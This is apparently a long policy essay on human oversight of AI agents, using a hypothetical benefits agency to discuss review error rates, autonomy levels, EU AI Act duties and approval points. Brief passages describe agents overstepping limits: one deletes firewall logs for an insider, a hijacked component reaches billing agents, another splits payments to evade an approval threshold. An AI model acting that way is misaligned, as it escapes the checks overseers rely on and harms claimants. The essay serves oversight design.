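Experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together cast doubt on the idea that a human should check everything. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in nearly all of which the person made the final decision. On average, the combination beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

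The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One group of researchers had tested different tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

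Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and all of it is now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since analyzed experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

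An agency should not rely too heavily on these averages. The experiments vary so widely that the pooled figure predicts little about any one workplace, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated pipeline. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, since an institution has to know in advance which one is better. Using the higher of two measured scores also biases the comparison slightly against the combination, because luck tends to inflate the higher score.

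Where the law forbids the agent to decide alone, as it does for suspensions at the benefits agency, the official and agent together should be compared with the official alone, and together they clearly do better. Where the agency may lawfully automate an action, they should be compared with the agent alone, and whoever wants to add a reviewer has to show that the reviewer improves the decisions.

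The 2026 analysis also found better results, on both comparisons, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that divided tasks this way. Still, it suggests that the agent could compare the records and the official could decide whether a claimant had good reason to be away from her address. Usually, the agent makes the whole decision and the official then makes it again.

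### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies argued over a much larger version of this question in November 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. They extend this reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention, where they say keeping people in charge would be unreasonable and perhaps morally wrong if AI has a proven record of outperforming everyone. Mills cited several past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including one from February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety depend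 on a decision. Amodei had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

Executives at other AI companies had been defending human control without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes him calling a cure for cancer that takes away all human agency and control over the future "a terrible sales pitch". Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Mills that people who work on AI safety extremely commonly expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

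Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to attribute such a view to him. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, he distinguished governing a society from completing a task. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but that even if they were right, nobody should trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He applied the same argument to government by AI. He described his view on tasks such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software as mixed. He said automation will save many lives, but he would consider limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace where jobs are at risk. He added that his rivals sell much the same products and that their slogans about human control do not change those products. Axios, which had published Mills's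 report, stood by it. AFP observed that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks or say what limits he would set on AI that improves itself.

The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel makes them appear, since all of them reject government by AI and all of their companies sell automation. The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but suspending someone's benefits is both. Software can complete the suspension, yet it is also an exercise of state power over someone who cannot take her claim to a competitor. One way to apply the distinction is to have people who answer to voters set the grounds for suspension, and to treat checking a claim against those grounds as a task. This works less well where the rule calls for discretion, because whoever decides what counts as a "good reason" for missing an appointment is partly making the rule.

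### When review reduces errors

For tasks that an institution may delegate, three numbers determine whether a reviewer reduces the number of errors:

- *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Out of *N* cases, the AI gets *eN* wrong and (1 − *e*)*N* right. Review removes *edN* errors and adds (1 − *e*)*fN* new ones. If both kinds of error cost the same, review helps only if

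*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the agent produces 2,000 results a day with *e* = 2%, so 40 are wrong, and a caseworker reviews them all. A hurried caseworker with *d* = 30% and *f* = 1% corrects 12 errors but wrongly changes about 20 correct results, which raises the total to about 48 errors. Even at a rate of 1%, the false alarms outnumber the corrections because the agent produces 49 correct results for every wrong one. A careful caseworker with *d* = 60% and *f* = 0.5% corrects 24 errors and introduces about 10, which lowers the total to about 26.

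Dividing both sides shows that a reviewer's *d*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. This ratio is 30 for the hurried caseworker and 120 for the careful one. The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves, as these daily totals for 2,000 claims show.

| AI error rate | *d*/*f* needed | Errors without review | With the hurried caseworker | With the careful caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 200 | 158 | 89 |
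| 2% | 49 | 40 | 48 | 26 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 10 | 27 | 14 |

The break-even error rate for any reviewer is *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.2% for the hurried caseworker and 0.83% for the careful one. If a model upgrade brings the error rate below that point, a reviewer who used to reduce errors will add more than she removes, even if she works as well as before. She may also become less careful, since people who rarely see mistakes tend to stop looking for them.

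The bird and hotel-review experiments are consistent with this. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both. With the birds, the final error rate fell to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, it rose to 31%. If people caught 30% of the errors there, they must also have overturned about 17% of the correct answers. Review helped in only one task despite the same AI accuracy, so an institution cannot tell from a vendor's accuracy figure whether review will help. It needs to measure *d* and *f* for its own staff on its own cases.

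### Unequal costs and the right to object

Errors are seldom equally harmful. A wrongful suspension can make someone lose her home, while a wrongly continued payment costs the agency money that it can try to recover. Suppose the agency decides that a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a wrongly continued payment. Suppose also that 10 of the agent's 40 daily errors are wrongful suspensions and the other 30 are wrongly continued payments. The table gives the totals for 20 working days, with the same *d* and *f* for both kinds of error. The cost column counts each wrongful suspension as 10 and each wrongly continued payment as 1.

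| Arrangement | Wrongful suspensions | Payments wrongly continued | All errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 600 | 800 | 2,600 |
| Careful caseworker reviews all 2,000 claims a day | 267 | 249 | 516 | 2,919 |
| Careful caseworker reviews only the 100 proposed suspensions | 80 | 609 | 689 | 1,409 |
| Hurried caseworker reviews only the 100 proposed suspensions | 140 | 618 | 758 | 2,018 |

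Reviewing every claim cuts errors by more than a third but does more harm than no review. Most claimants are entitled to their money, so even a careful caseworker reviewing every claim will wrongly stop some of their payments. Reviewing only the proposed suspensions leaves more errors in total but roughly halves the harm. Even the hurried caseworker helps there, because one in ten of the proposed suspensions is wrong. The factor of ten is a moral judgement that experiments can't settle, so the agency should record it where others can dispute it.

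Letting claimants contest a proposed suspension also changes the calculation, because they know things that neither the agent nor the official does. Suppose the agency sends each of the 100 people a notice with the reasons and gives them ten days to reply before any suspension. The agent has wrongly picked out ten of them. Six of those ten reply, and the official sides with five. She also accepts a false excuse from one of the other 90. The replies alone then give *d* = 50% and *f* of about 1%, which is a good result where one proposal in ten is wrong. However, the agency makes ten more days of payments to people who are not entitled to them. The official also cannot treat silence as agreement, because the four wrongly chosen people who did not reply may be in hospital.

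If the agent improved so much that the official's review added more errors than it removed, accuracy would be a good reason for the agency to ask the legislature to stop requiring her signature. But it would not be a reason to stop hearing claimants who object, because they are entitled to an answer from someone who can change the decision, whatever the average error rate.

### Setting the level for each action

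A single autonomy level for a whole system is usually too coarse, because the same agent can take trivial and ruinous actions. The agency should list what the agent can do and sort the actions by four properties:

- **Severity:** how bad the result is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can fully undo it, including its effects on people's lives. Paying arrears does not undo an eviction.
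- **Speed:** how soon the harm follows, compared with how soon someone could notice and step in. Speed sometimes favours autonomy, as when a bank has to block a stolen card before the thief uses it.
- **Ability to check:** whether a person can tell that the action is right, from evidence other than the agent's own account, before the harm occurs.

Before choosing a level of delegation, the agency should limit the actions available to the agent, because those limits hold even when a reviewer is inattentive. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. Closer supervision might have caught this, but the agent could not have done it without access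 to the logs.

The guidance also recommends asking whether the organisation needs the process at all, since dropping a low-value task can be safer than giving it to an agent. Agents that operate an ordinary computer and browser need particular care because, as IMDA points out, they can do anything a person could do there. The agency therefore has to restrict the account such an agent logs in with.

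For the actions that remain, IMDA publishes a scale of human involvement, which it adapts from the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. It has four levels:

1. *Agent proposes, human operates.* A person reviews and approves every action.
2. *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before it writes to a database or makes a payment, and a person can pause it or take over at any time.
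3. *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
4. *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The benefits agency might sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Speed of harm | Ability to check | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
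| Compare records and report what they show | Low | Full | Slow | Good | Level 4 |
| Restore a payment after an employer corrects a record | Low | The agency can recover an overpayment | Slow | Good | Level 3 at first, then level 4 |
| Write to a claimant to ask for documents | Medium | A second letter can correct the first | Days | Good | Level 3, with approval for anyone the agency has marked as vulnerable |
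| Suspend a payment | High | Partial | Days | Partial, because the records may not show a good reason for an absence | Level 2, with the official's approval each time |
| Change a claimant's bank details | High | Poor once the money has gone | Minutes | Poor | Outside the action-space |

When an agency sets a level, it should state, before it has any results, what evidence would change that level. At level 3, for example, the agency treats every restored payment as a critical step, and the careful caseworker approves each one. Her approval reduces errors only if the agent's error rate is above her break-even rate of 0.83%. A colleague then decides a random 400 restorations without seeing the agent's answers and finds that the agent made no errors. With 95% confidence, the agent's true error rate is below about 0.75%, so the caseworker's approval probably no longer reduces errors. Wrongly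 refusing a restoration also does more harm than wrongly granting one, because it leaves someone without money, and this strengthens the case for level 4.

No audit could justify the same move for suspensions, because the statute reserves them for the official. Even without the statute, a good average result would not be enough. The agent's failures in the paired tests all involved claimants in refuges, and a random sample of 400 suspensions might include very few of them. The agency would need separate evidence for each group that the agent could plausibly misjudge. It would also need to run the same claims several times, because models are much less consistent than their single-try scores suggest.

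Evidence for lowering a level can be weaker than evidence for raising it, because a false alarm only creates some extra work. The agency might repeat the audit of 400 restorations every month and return to level 3 if it finds five or more errors. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the audit would find that many by chance in about one month in 20. If the rate had risen to 2%, it would find that many in about nine months out of ten. The agency should also return to level 3, without waiting for the audit, if successful appeals jump. It should do the same if the law changes or the model is updated, since the earlier results then describe a different task or agent.

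## Dividing the duties among provider, deployer, operator and decision-maker

Someone has to run the monthly audit of restored payments, and whoever is responsible for lowering the agent's level after a model update has to be told about the update. An institution that wants control over an AI system therefore has to assign each duty to a particular person. The parties often dispute these assignments, because each can point to another that seems better placed.

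### Four principles and one duty

The usual principles give a duty to whoever can prevent the harm, whoever knows most about it, whoever gains from the system, or whoever holds public authority over the decision. At the benefits agency, these principles lead to different answers even about who should do something as simple as checking that an employment record belongs to the claimant and not to someone with the same name. Suppose shared names cause four of the ten wrongful suspensions that the agent proposes each day.

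The provider is better placed than the official to prevent these errors. If it made the agent compare dates of birth as well as names, it might eliminate three of the four errors, and other agencies that use the product would benefit too. The official could catch the same errors by comparing the dates herself, but an extra minute on each of her 100 cases would increase her reviewing time from 400 minutes a day to 500, which is more than the 480 minutes she works.

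If knowledge alone decided who must check a match, the duty would go to the claimant. The provider's engineers know how the matching works, and caseworkers know which names are common locally, but the claimant knows best whether she has an undeclared job. She would then have to prove that she is not somebody else. Inviting her to reply is a good way to catch errors, but making the check her duty would be hardest on people who are in hospital or cannot read the letter.

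The agency probably gains most, since it saves staff time and stops payments it does not owe. The provider also gains, and if its fee rises with the number of suspensions, it profits from mistaken ones too. Public authority is a reason to assign duties to the official, because only she may suspend a benefit and a court can ask her to justify doing so.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, combine prevention and knowledge in a formula for sharing out responsibility once harm has occurred. They measure a party's causal contribution as

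*κ* = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with that party's decisions removed or neutralised)

A party's share is proportional to *κ* if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is zero otherwise. Suppose a claimant who shares a name with an employed person has an 8% chance of being wrongly suspended. The provider could have cut this to 2% by matching on dates of birth, so its *κ* is 6 percentage points. The official could have cut it to 4% by refusing to sign without seeing the dates, so her *κ* is 4 points. If both could have foreseen the error, their shares are in the ratio 6 to 4. If her screen never displayed the dates and nobody had warned her about shared names, her share is probably zero. The test is what a reasonably informed person in her role should have foreseen, so she can't reduce her share by declining to read the warnings. Any remaining responsibility falls on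 institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring, but didn't.

Hu and colleagues accept that investigators would have to estimate *κ* from logs and reruns because nobody observes it directly. The formula is also limited as a way to divide duties in advance, because it leaves out what prevention costs and who has the right to decide. For example, being very good at preventing errors would not give a provider the right to suspend people's benefits.

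The principles conflict less if each settles a different question. Prevention and knowledge are good guides to who should perform a duty, gain is a good reason to make someone pay for it, and public authority determines which decisions the agency may not delegate to a contractor. Under this approach, the provider must build and test the comparison of birth dates, and the agency pays for it through the contract. The official still makes the decision and refuses to sign if the dates are missing.

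### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties broadly this way, according to who controls a system's design and who controls its use. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The benefits agent is one of these. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

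Article 14 concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's consolidated version, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

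- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's known limitations, its oversight measures and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. In the failing agency described earlier, the provider would have had to state that the agent could not recognise a hospital stay.

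Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must use the agent according to the instructions, monitor it, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell claimants that it uses the agent in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so some wrongful suspensions may count even if nobody is physically hurt.

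Public bodies have further duties. Before first use, the agency must assess the agent's likely effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover how people will oversee the agent and how claimants can complain. The agency may not use the agent unless it is registered in the EU database. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules of financial services law.

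The Act has little detail on the people inside the deployer. It refers only to the "natural persons" who carry out oversight, without separating the team at the dashboard from the official who signs. The agency would do better to appoint the lead operator to this role than the official, whose signature helps to produce each suspension and who would therefore be overseeing her own work. The lead operator can see both what the agent proposes and how often the official refuses.

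*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act leaves a larger gap. On its reading, a provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer is not required to implement them, because the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. The Act's text gives some support to a stricter reading. Article 13 makes the oversight measures part of the instructions, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which would be odd if implementation were optional. Until a court or regulator settles the matter, an agency should write the measures into its own rules instead of relying on the Act to impose them.

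None of these duties binds the benefits agency yet. Under the July 2026 amendments, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system already in service on the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The benefits agency could therefore run its present agent for more than three years before the duties apply, unless someone significantly redesigns it. Until then, claimants would depend on the agency's own arrangements.

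### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently. The last case is probably the easiest to trigger by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) points out that an organisation can become a provider without developing anything, for instance by setting up an agent in a general-purpose tool to sift CVs. A caseworker who configured an office assistant to recommend suspensions could likewise make the benefits agency a provider.

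The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate with the new provider by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency that ignored that restriction would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needed to perform them.

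A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed. The conformity assessment is the process for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings, that is likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is much less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through settings that the vendor supplied, although this could change who gets an interview.

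The benefits agency has similar settings. Lowering the amount of contradictory evidence the agent needs before proposing a suspension may change the risk to claimants more than a new version of the software would. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, because its scope determines who has to reassess later changes. If a provider assesses only the default settings, the agency may be responsible for every other combination. Before signing the contract, the agency should therefore ask which settings and updates the assessment covers.

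CERRE also describes a case that Article 25 handles badly, in which a general-purpose agent with access to an organisation's systems begins contributing to a high-risk task that nobody deployed it for. The article depends on identifying a party that changed the purpose, but here the purpose emerged from the agent's own behaviour. Limiting the agent's access would at least make this less likely while the law remains unclear.

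### Whether anyone can read and halt an agent in time

Gardhouse and colleagues object more fundamentally that Article 14 assumes overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse it. Agents can act faster than anyone can follow, and may work in groups or create further agents. An automatic kill switch works only for events someone anticipated. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after the agent has taken an irreversible action. The provider also depends on the model developer for information about the model's behaviour, and the Act does not require the developer to disclose enough of it.

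In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, and the business had lost money by the end of the month. Claude had repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and given large discounts to employees who asked for them. A person approving each sale might well have missed the problem, since a single discount is harmless. A review of the month's accounts would have shown the losses, but too late to prevent them.

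*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires the form of oversight to vary with the risk in each instance, and that no existing system for enforcing rules on running agents can do this. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to set out the technical details of the requirements on logging, transparency and oversight.

Part of the objection is too strong. A person can press a stop button for a reason that no designer foresaw, so only automatic triggers depend on anticipating the event. Some agents also act slowly enough for people to respond. The benefits agent's suspensions wait for the official's approval, and her difficulty is understanding the cases in time. The objection is stronger against the agent's other actions, such as the letters it sends without approval.

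In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept much of the objection. They agree that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and that reviewing overall patterns catches some harms too late. They propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. A person first writes down the agent's rules, values and limits, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter to someone. The agent then works within them. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's stated justifications, and revises the limits for the next round. They argue that this is still oversight during use, and so arguably satisfies Article 14.

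Baum and colleagues adapt an older account of supervision by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning a task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up because attention drifts, so they put more of the effort into planning, teaching and learning. They also explain why limits for software must be more explicit than instructions to staff. A new caseworker learns what matters from colleagues, and her manager can correct a misunderstanding by talking to her. An agent lacks this professional background, and a conversation may not change how it behaves.

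The benefits agency could base one such limit on the official's eight-hour working day. At four minutes a case, she can review 120 proposals a day, so the agency could have the agent stop proposing suspensions at 120 and alert the lead operator. Nobody would have to watch the agent continuously. The provider would have to build the cap and the agency would have to choose the number, which fits the division of duties between Articles 14 and 26.

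The reply is convincing for harms that someone can describe in advance, but less so for others. A cap on suspensions would not have stopped the agent from matching the wrong people at its normal rate. Limits also have to be enforced, so the cap should be built into the payment software, not only written in the agent's instructions. Baum and colleagues present limits set in advance as a complement to live intervention, and Article 14 still requires a way to halt the system.

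### Duties inside the deployer and in its contracts

Singapore's framework covers how a deployer can divide duties among its own staff, which the AI Act mostly leaves to the deployer. IMDA suggests dividing them among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, what data they may reach, and how to escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the rules and report faults.

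PwC Singapore divides the duties more specifically for an agent system that drafts parts of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the purpose is appropriate and remains accountable for responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, and subject specialists check every draft before anyone relies on it. The team that built the system watches for changes to the underlying model and manages updates, so the people reading the drafts do not have to spot those changes themselves.

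A benefits agency would need to adapt both schemes. IMDA's "users" include any employee who makes decisions with an agent's output, so the category does not separate an official with statutory power from a colleague who uses the agent to find a document. IMDA's scheme also has product teams test the agents they build. This is a sensible first check, but someone who did not build the agent should decide whether the results are good enough.

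IMDA relies on contracts to divide duties outside the organisation. The deployer should agree terms with each supplier on matters such as security, performance guarantees and data protection, and obtain disclosures about what the agent can do and how it handles data. It should also look for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it used. If a supplier cannot provide these features, the deployer should consider an alternative or limit what it uses the agent for. A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. The AI Act helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its own suppliers, including the model developer, on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

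Security guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance describes a customer-support agent that includes a scheduling component from another company. The organisation gives the component broad access at start-up without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent relies on stored permissions, can use account functions that should have required a new check for every request. The attacker then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. Granting access is therefore a continuing duty, and whoever holds it needs to know about every component as well as every agent. The guidance also advises organisations to treat AI security as part of their existing cybersecurity, which is a good reason to give this duty to the head of IT security rather than a separate AI team.

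### Moving responsibility to a licensed company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than the AI Act or Singapore's framework, because it relieves the user of responsibility for the driving. Before the public may use a car's self-driving feature, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and accept general responsibility for how the car drives itself. Regulators can penalise the company or withdraw its authorisation. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the feature is on. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as having insurance.

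The car may ask her to take over, but it must give her enough time and deal with the situation safely if she does not respond. For journeys with nobody ready to drive, such as robotaxi trips, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. This operator is a company, unlike the operators at the agency's dashboard. Either company can commit a criminal offence by withholding safety information from the regulator. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

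The Act deals well with duties that a person has no real ability to perform. Someone reading in the driving seat can hardly prevent a collision that develops in half a second, so the law gives the duty to the company that designed the car's response. A regulator first checks that the company has the competence and money to do what it has promised. The rule on handing back control would suit many other systems. For example, if the benefits agent passes a difficult case to the official, she should have time to understand it, and the payment should continue if she does not answer.

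Transferring responsibility works less well for benefits than for driving because suspending a benefit, unlike driving, is an exercise of state power. A legislature could excuse the official for errors she had no means of seeing and license the provider to answer for them. But even if the provider were responsible for the matching method, the agency and its official would still be responsible for the decision to stop someone's income.

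### The benefits agency's table

The table lists an accountable holder for each of the agency's duties. This person must make sure the duty gets done, though others may do much of the work. One person can hold several duties, but each duty has only one holder at a time. The titles are examples.

| Duty | Accountable holder | Powers the holder needs | Information the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
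| Testing each release | Provider's product director | To delay a release | The agency's rules, realistic test claims, and notice of changes from the model developer |
| Accepting each release | Agency's assurance manager | To refuse a release or return to the previous one | The provider's results, known failures, and the agency's own paired tests |
| Setting limits | Head of payments | To remove an action or a kind of claim from the agent | The statute, test results, complaints, and the official's capacity |
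| Granting access | Head of IT security | To issue, narrow and revoke every account the agent uses | A current list of tools, components and permissions |
| Monitoring | Lead operator on duty | To open any claim and call in specialists | Live counts of proposals, refusals, letters and faults, with normal ranges |
| Approving suspensions | The official | To refuse or ask for more evidence, with no target to meet | The conflicting records, dates of birth, and the claimant's reply |
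| Stopping the agent | Lead operator on duty | To stop it without asking a manager or the provider | What a stop will do to unfinished work |
| Logging | Agency's records manager | To obtain logs from the provider and prevent their deletion | Which model version, records and people contributed to each suspension |
| Reporting incidents | Head of compliance | To report to the regulator and the provider without clearance from the head of payments | Alerts, successful appeals, and warnings from the provider |
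| Telling claimants | Head of claimant services | To delay a suspension until the notice has gone out | The reasons in plain language, and each claimant's needs and contact details |
| Hearing appeals | Appeals officer outside the payments department | To restore a payment and order arrears | The full file, the claimant's evidence, and the agent's known failures |

Only one duty holder, the product director, works for the provider, although the provider has many other duties under the AI Act. The agency cannot direct the provider's staff, so the contract has to make the product director's duty enforceable. The contract should also give the agency's own duty holders what they need from the provider. For example, the records manager has no power over logs on the provider's servers unless the agency negotiated it. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short if claimants can appeal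 later than that, so the agency should keep them at least until the last possible appeal has ended.

The product director is now responsible for the shared-name check as part of testing. The assurance manager must include pairs of claimants with the same name in her own tests, but her duty is to decide whether to accept the release, and her approval does not excuse the director. The official must refuse a case if the dates of birth are missing or different. Approval points for the agent's other actions, and the question of who must compensate a claimant, need separate treatment.

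### How a division of duties fails

Institutions sometimes assign people duties without the power to perform them. Suppose the employment register goes offline one morning and the agent starts writing to claimants for payslips the agency already has, sending 60 letters an hour. The lead operator notices within ten minutes, but only the provider can stop the agent, and the contract allows its support desk four hours to respond. If the desk takes the full four hours, about 250 people will have received a letter suggesting that their income is at risk. If the operator could stop the agent herself, the number would be about ten. The agency made her responsible for monitoring the agent but did not reserve the power for her to stop it, so blaming her afterwards would be unfair and useless.

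A similar failure occurs if the holder has the power to act but not the information. An appeals officer who can restore any payment will still uphold wrongful suspensions if the only evidence in the file is the agent's own summary. The powers and information listed in the table therefore matter as much as the names. The agency can test them, for example by asking the lead operator to stop the agent during a quiet hour or the records manager to reconstruct one suspension from the logs.

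Two people who share a duty can also do worse than one. Suppose the agency makes an operator and the official jointly responsible for catching wrongful suspensions. If each works carefully and independently catches 60% of the errors, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 16%. But each may be less careful because the other is also checking. If their rates fall to 30%, together they catch 51%, which is worse than one careful person alone. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent if they read the same screen. A second check can still be worthwhile, but the agency should make it a different task and assign it to a different person. The operator might look for unusual patterns across the day's proposals while the official judges each case.

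Model updates can easily end up with no one responsible for them, because each party can see them as someone else's routine maintenance. CERRE gives an example from a hospital in which four systems from different vendors pass their results along. One vendor updates its tool for estimating surgical risk, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared the change in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the ward's warning system uses those risk scores to set its alarms, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

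The benefits agency could have the same problem. Suppose the model developer releases a better model and the provider installs it overnight. The agent now detects more real contradictions and proposes 130 suspensions a day instead of 100. The provider's tests show higher accuracy, and the operators see a busy but functioning system. But the official does not have time to review 130 cases carefully, so she starts to hurry and her reviews get worse. The cap of 120 would expose the change on the first day, but by then the new model would already be handling claims.

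IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, and says that a model update may need a full governance review while a small change to the agent's instructions may need much less. At the benefits agency, accepting a release is therefore a separate duty. The contract should require the provider to give notice, perhaps 30 days, before it changes the model, and to keep the old version available until the assurance manager has run the paired tests and compared the expected number of proposals with the official's capacity. The provider needs the same commitments from the model developer, since it can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about in advance. If the developer withdraws the old version before the tests are complete, the agency should return the suspension work to caseworkers until the assurance manager accepts the new one.

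## Choosing which actions need approval

The official approves every suspension because the statute requires it. For the agent's other actions, the agency has to choose the approval points, the steps at which the system must wait for a person's consent. Harmful actions go unchecked if there are too few, but if there are too many, reviewers spend their attention on harmless requests and may approve harmful ones without proper scrutiny.

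### Where approval points belong

IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making a payment or sending a message. It also recommends requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its task or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount.

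An agent can easily bypass an amount limit without trying. Suppose the benefits agency requires approval for any arrears payment above €2,000. An agent that pays arrears month by month could pay one claimant €6,000 without triggering the rule. The limit should also apply to the total paid to each claimant and the total the agent pays out in a day.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order in which software can apply approval rules. The software first blocks every action on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore goes to a person by default.

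The list of actions that need approval can often be short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo many mistakes. The share of irreversible actions would be higher at an agency that sends letters and stops people's income.

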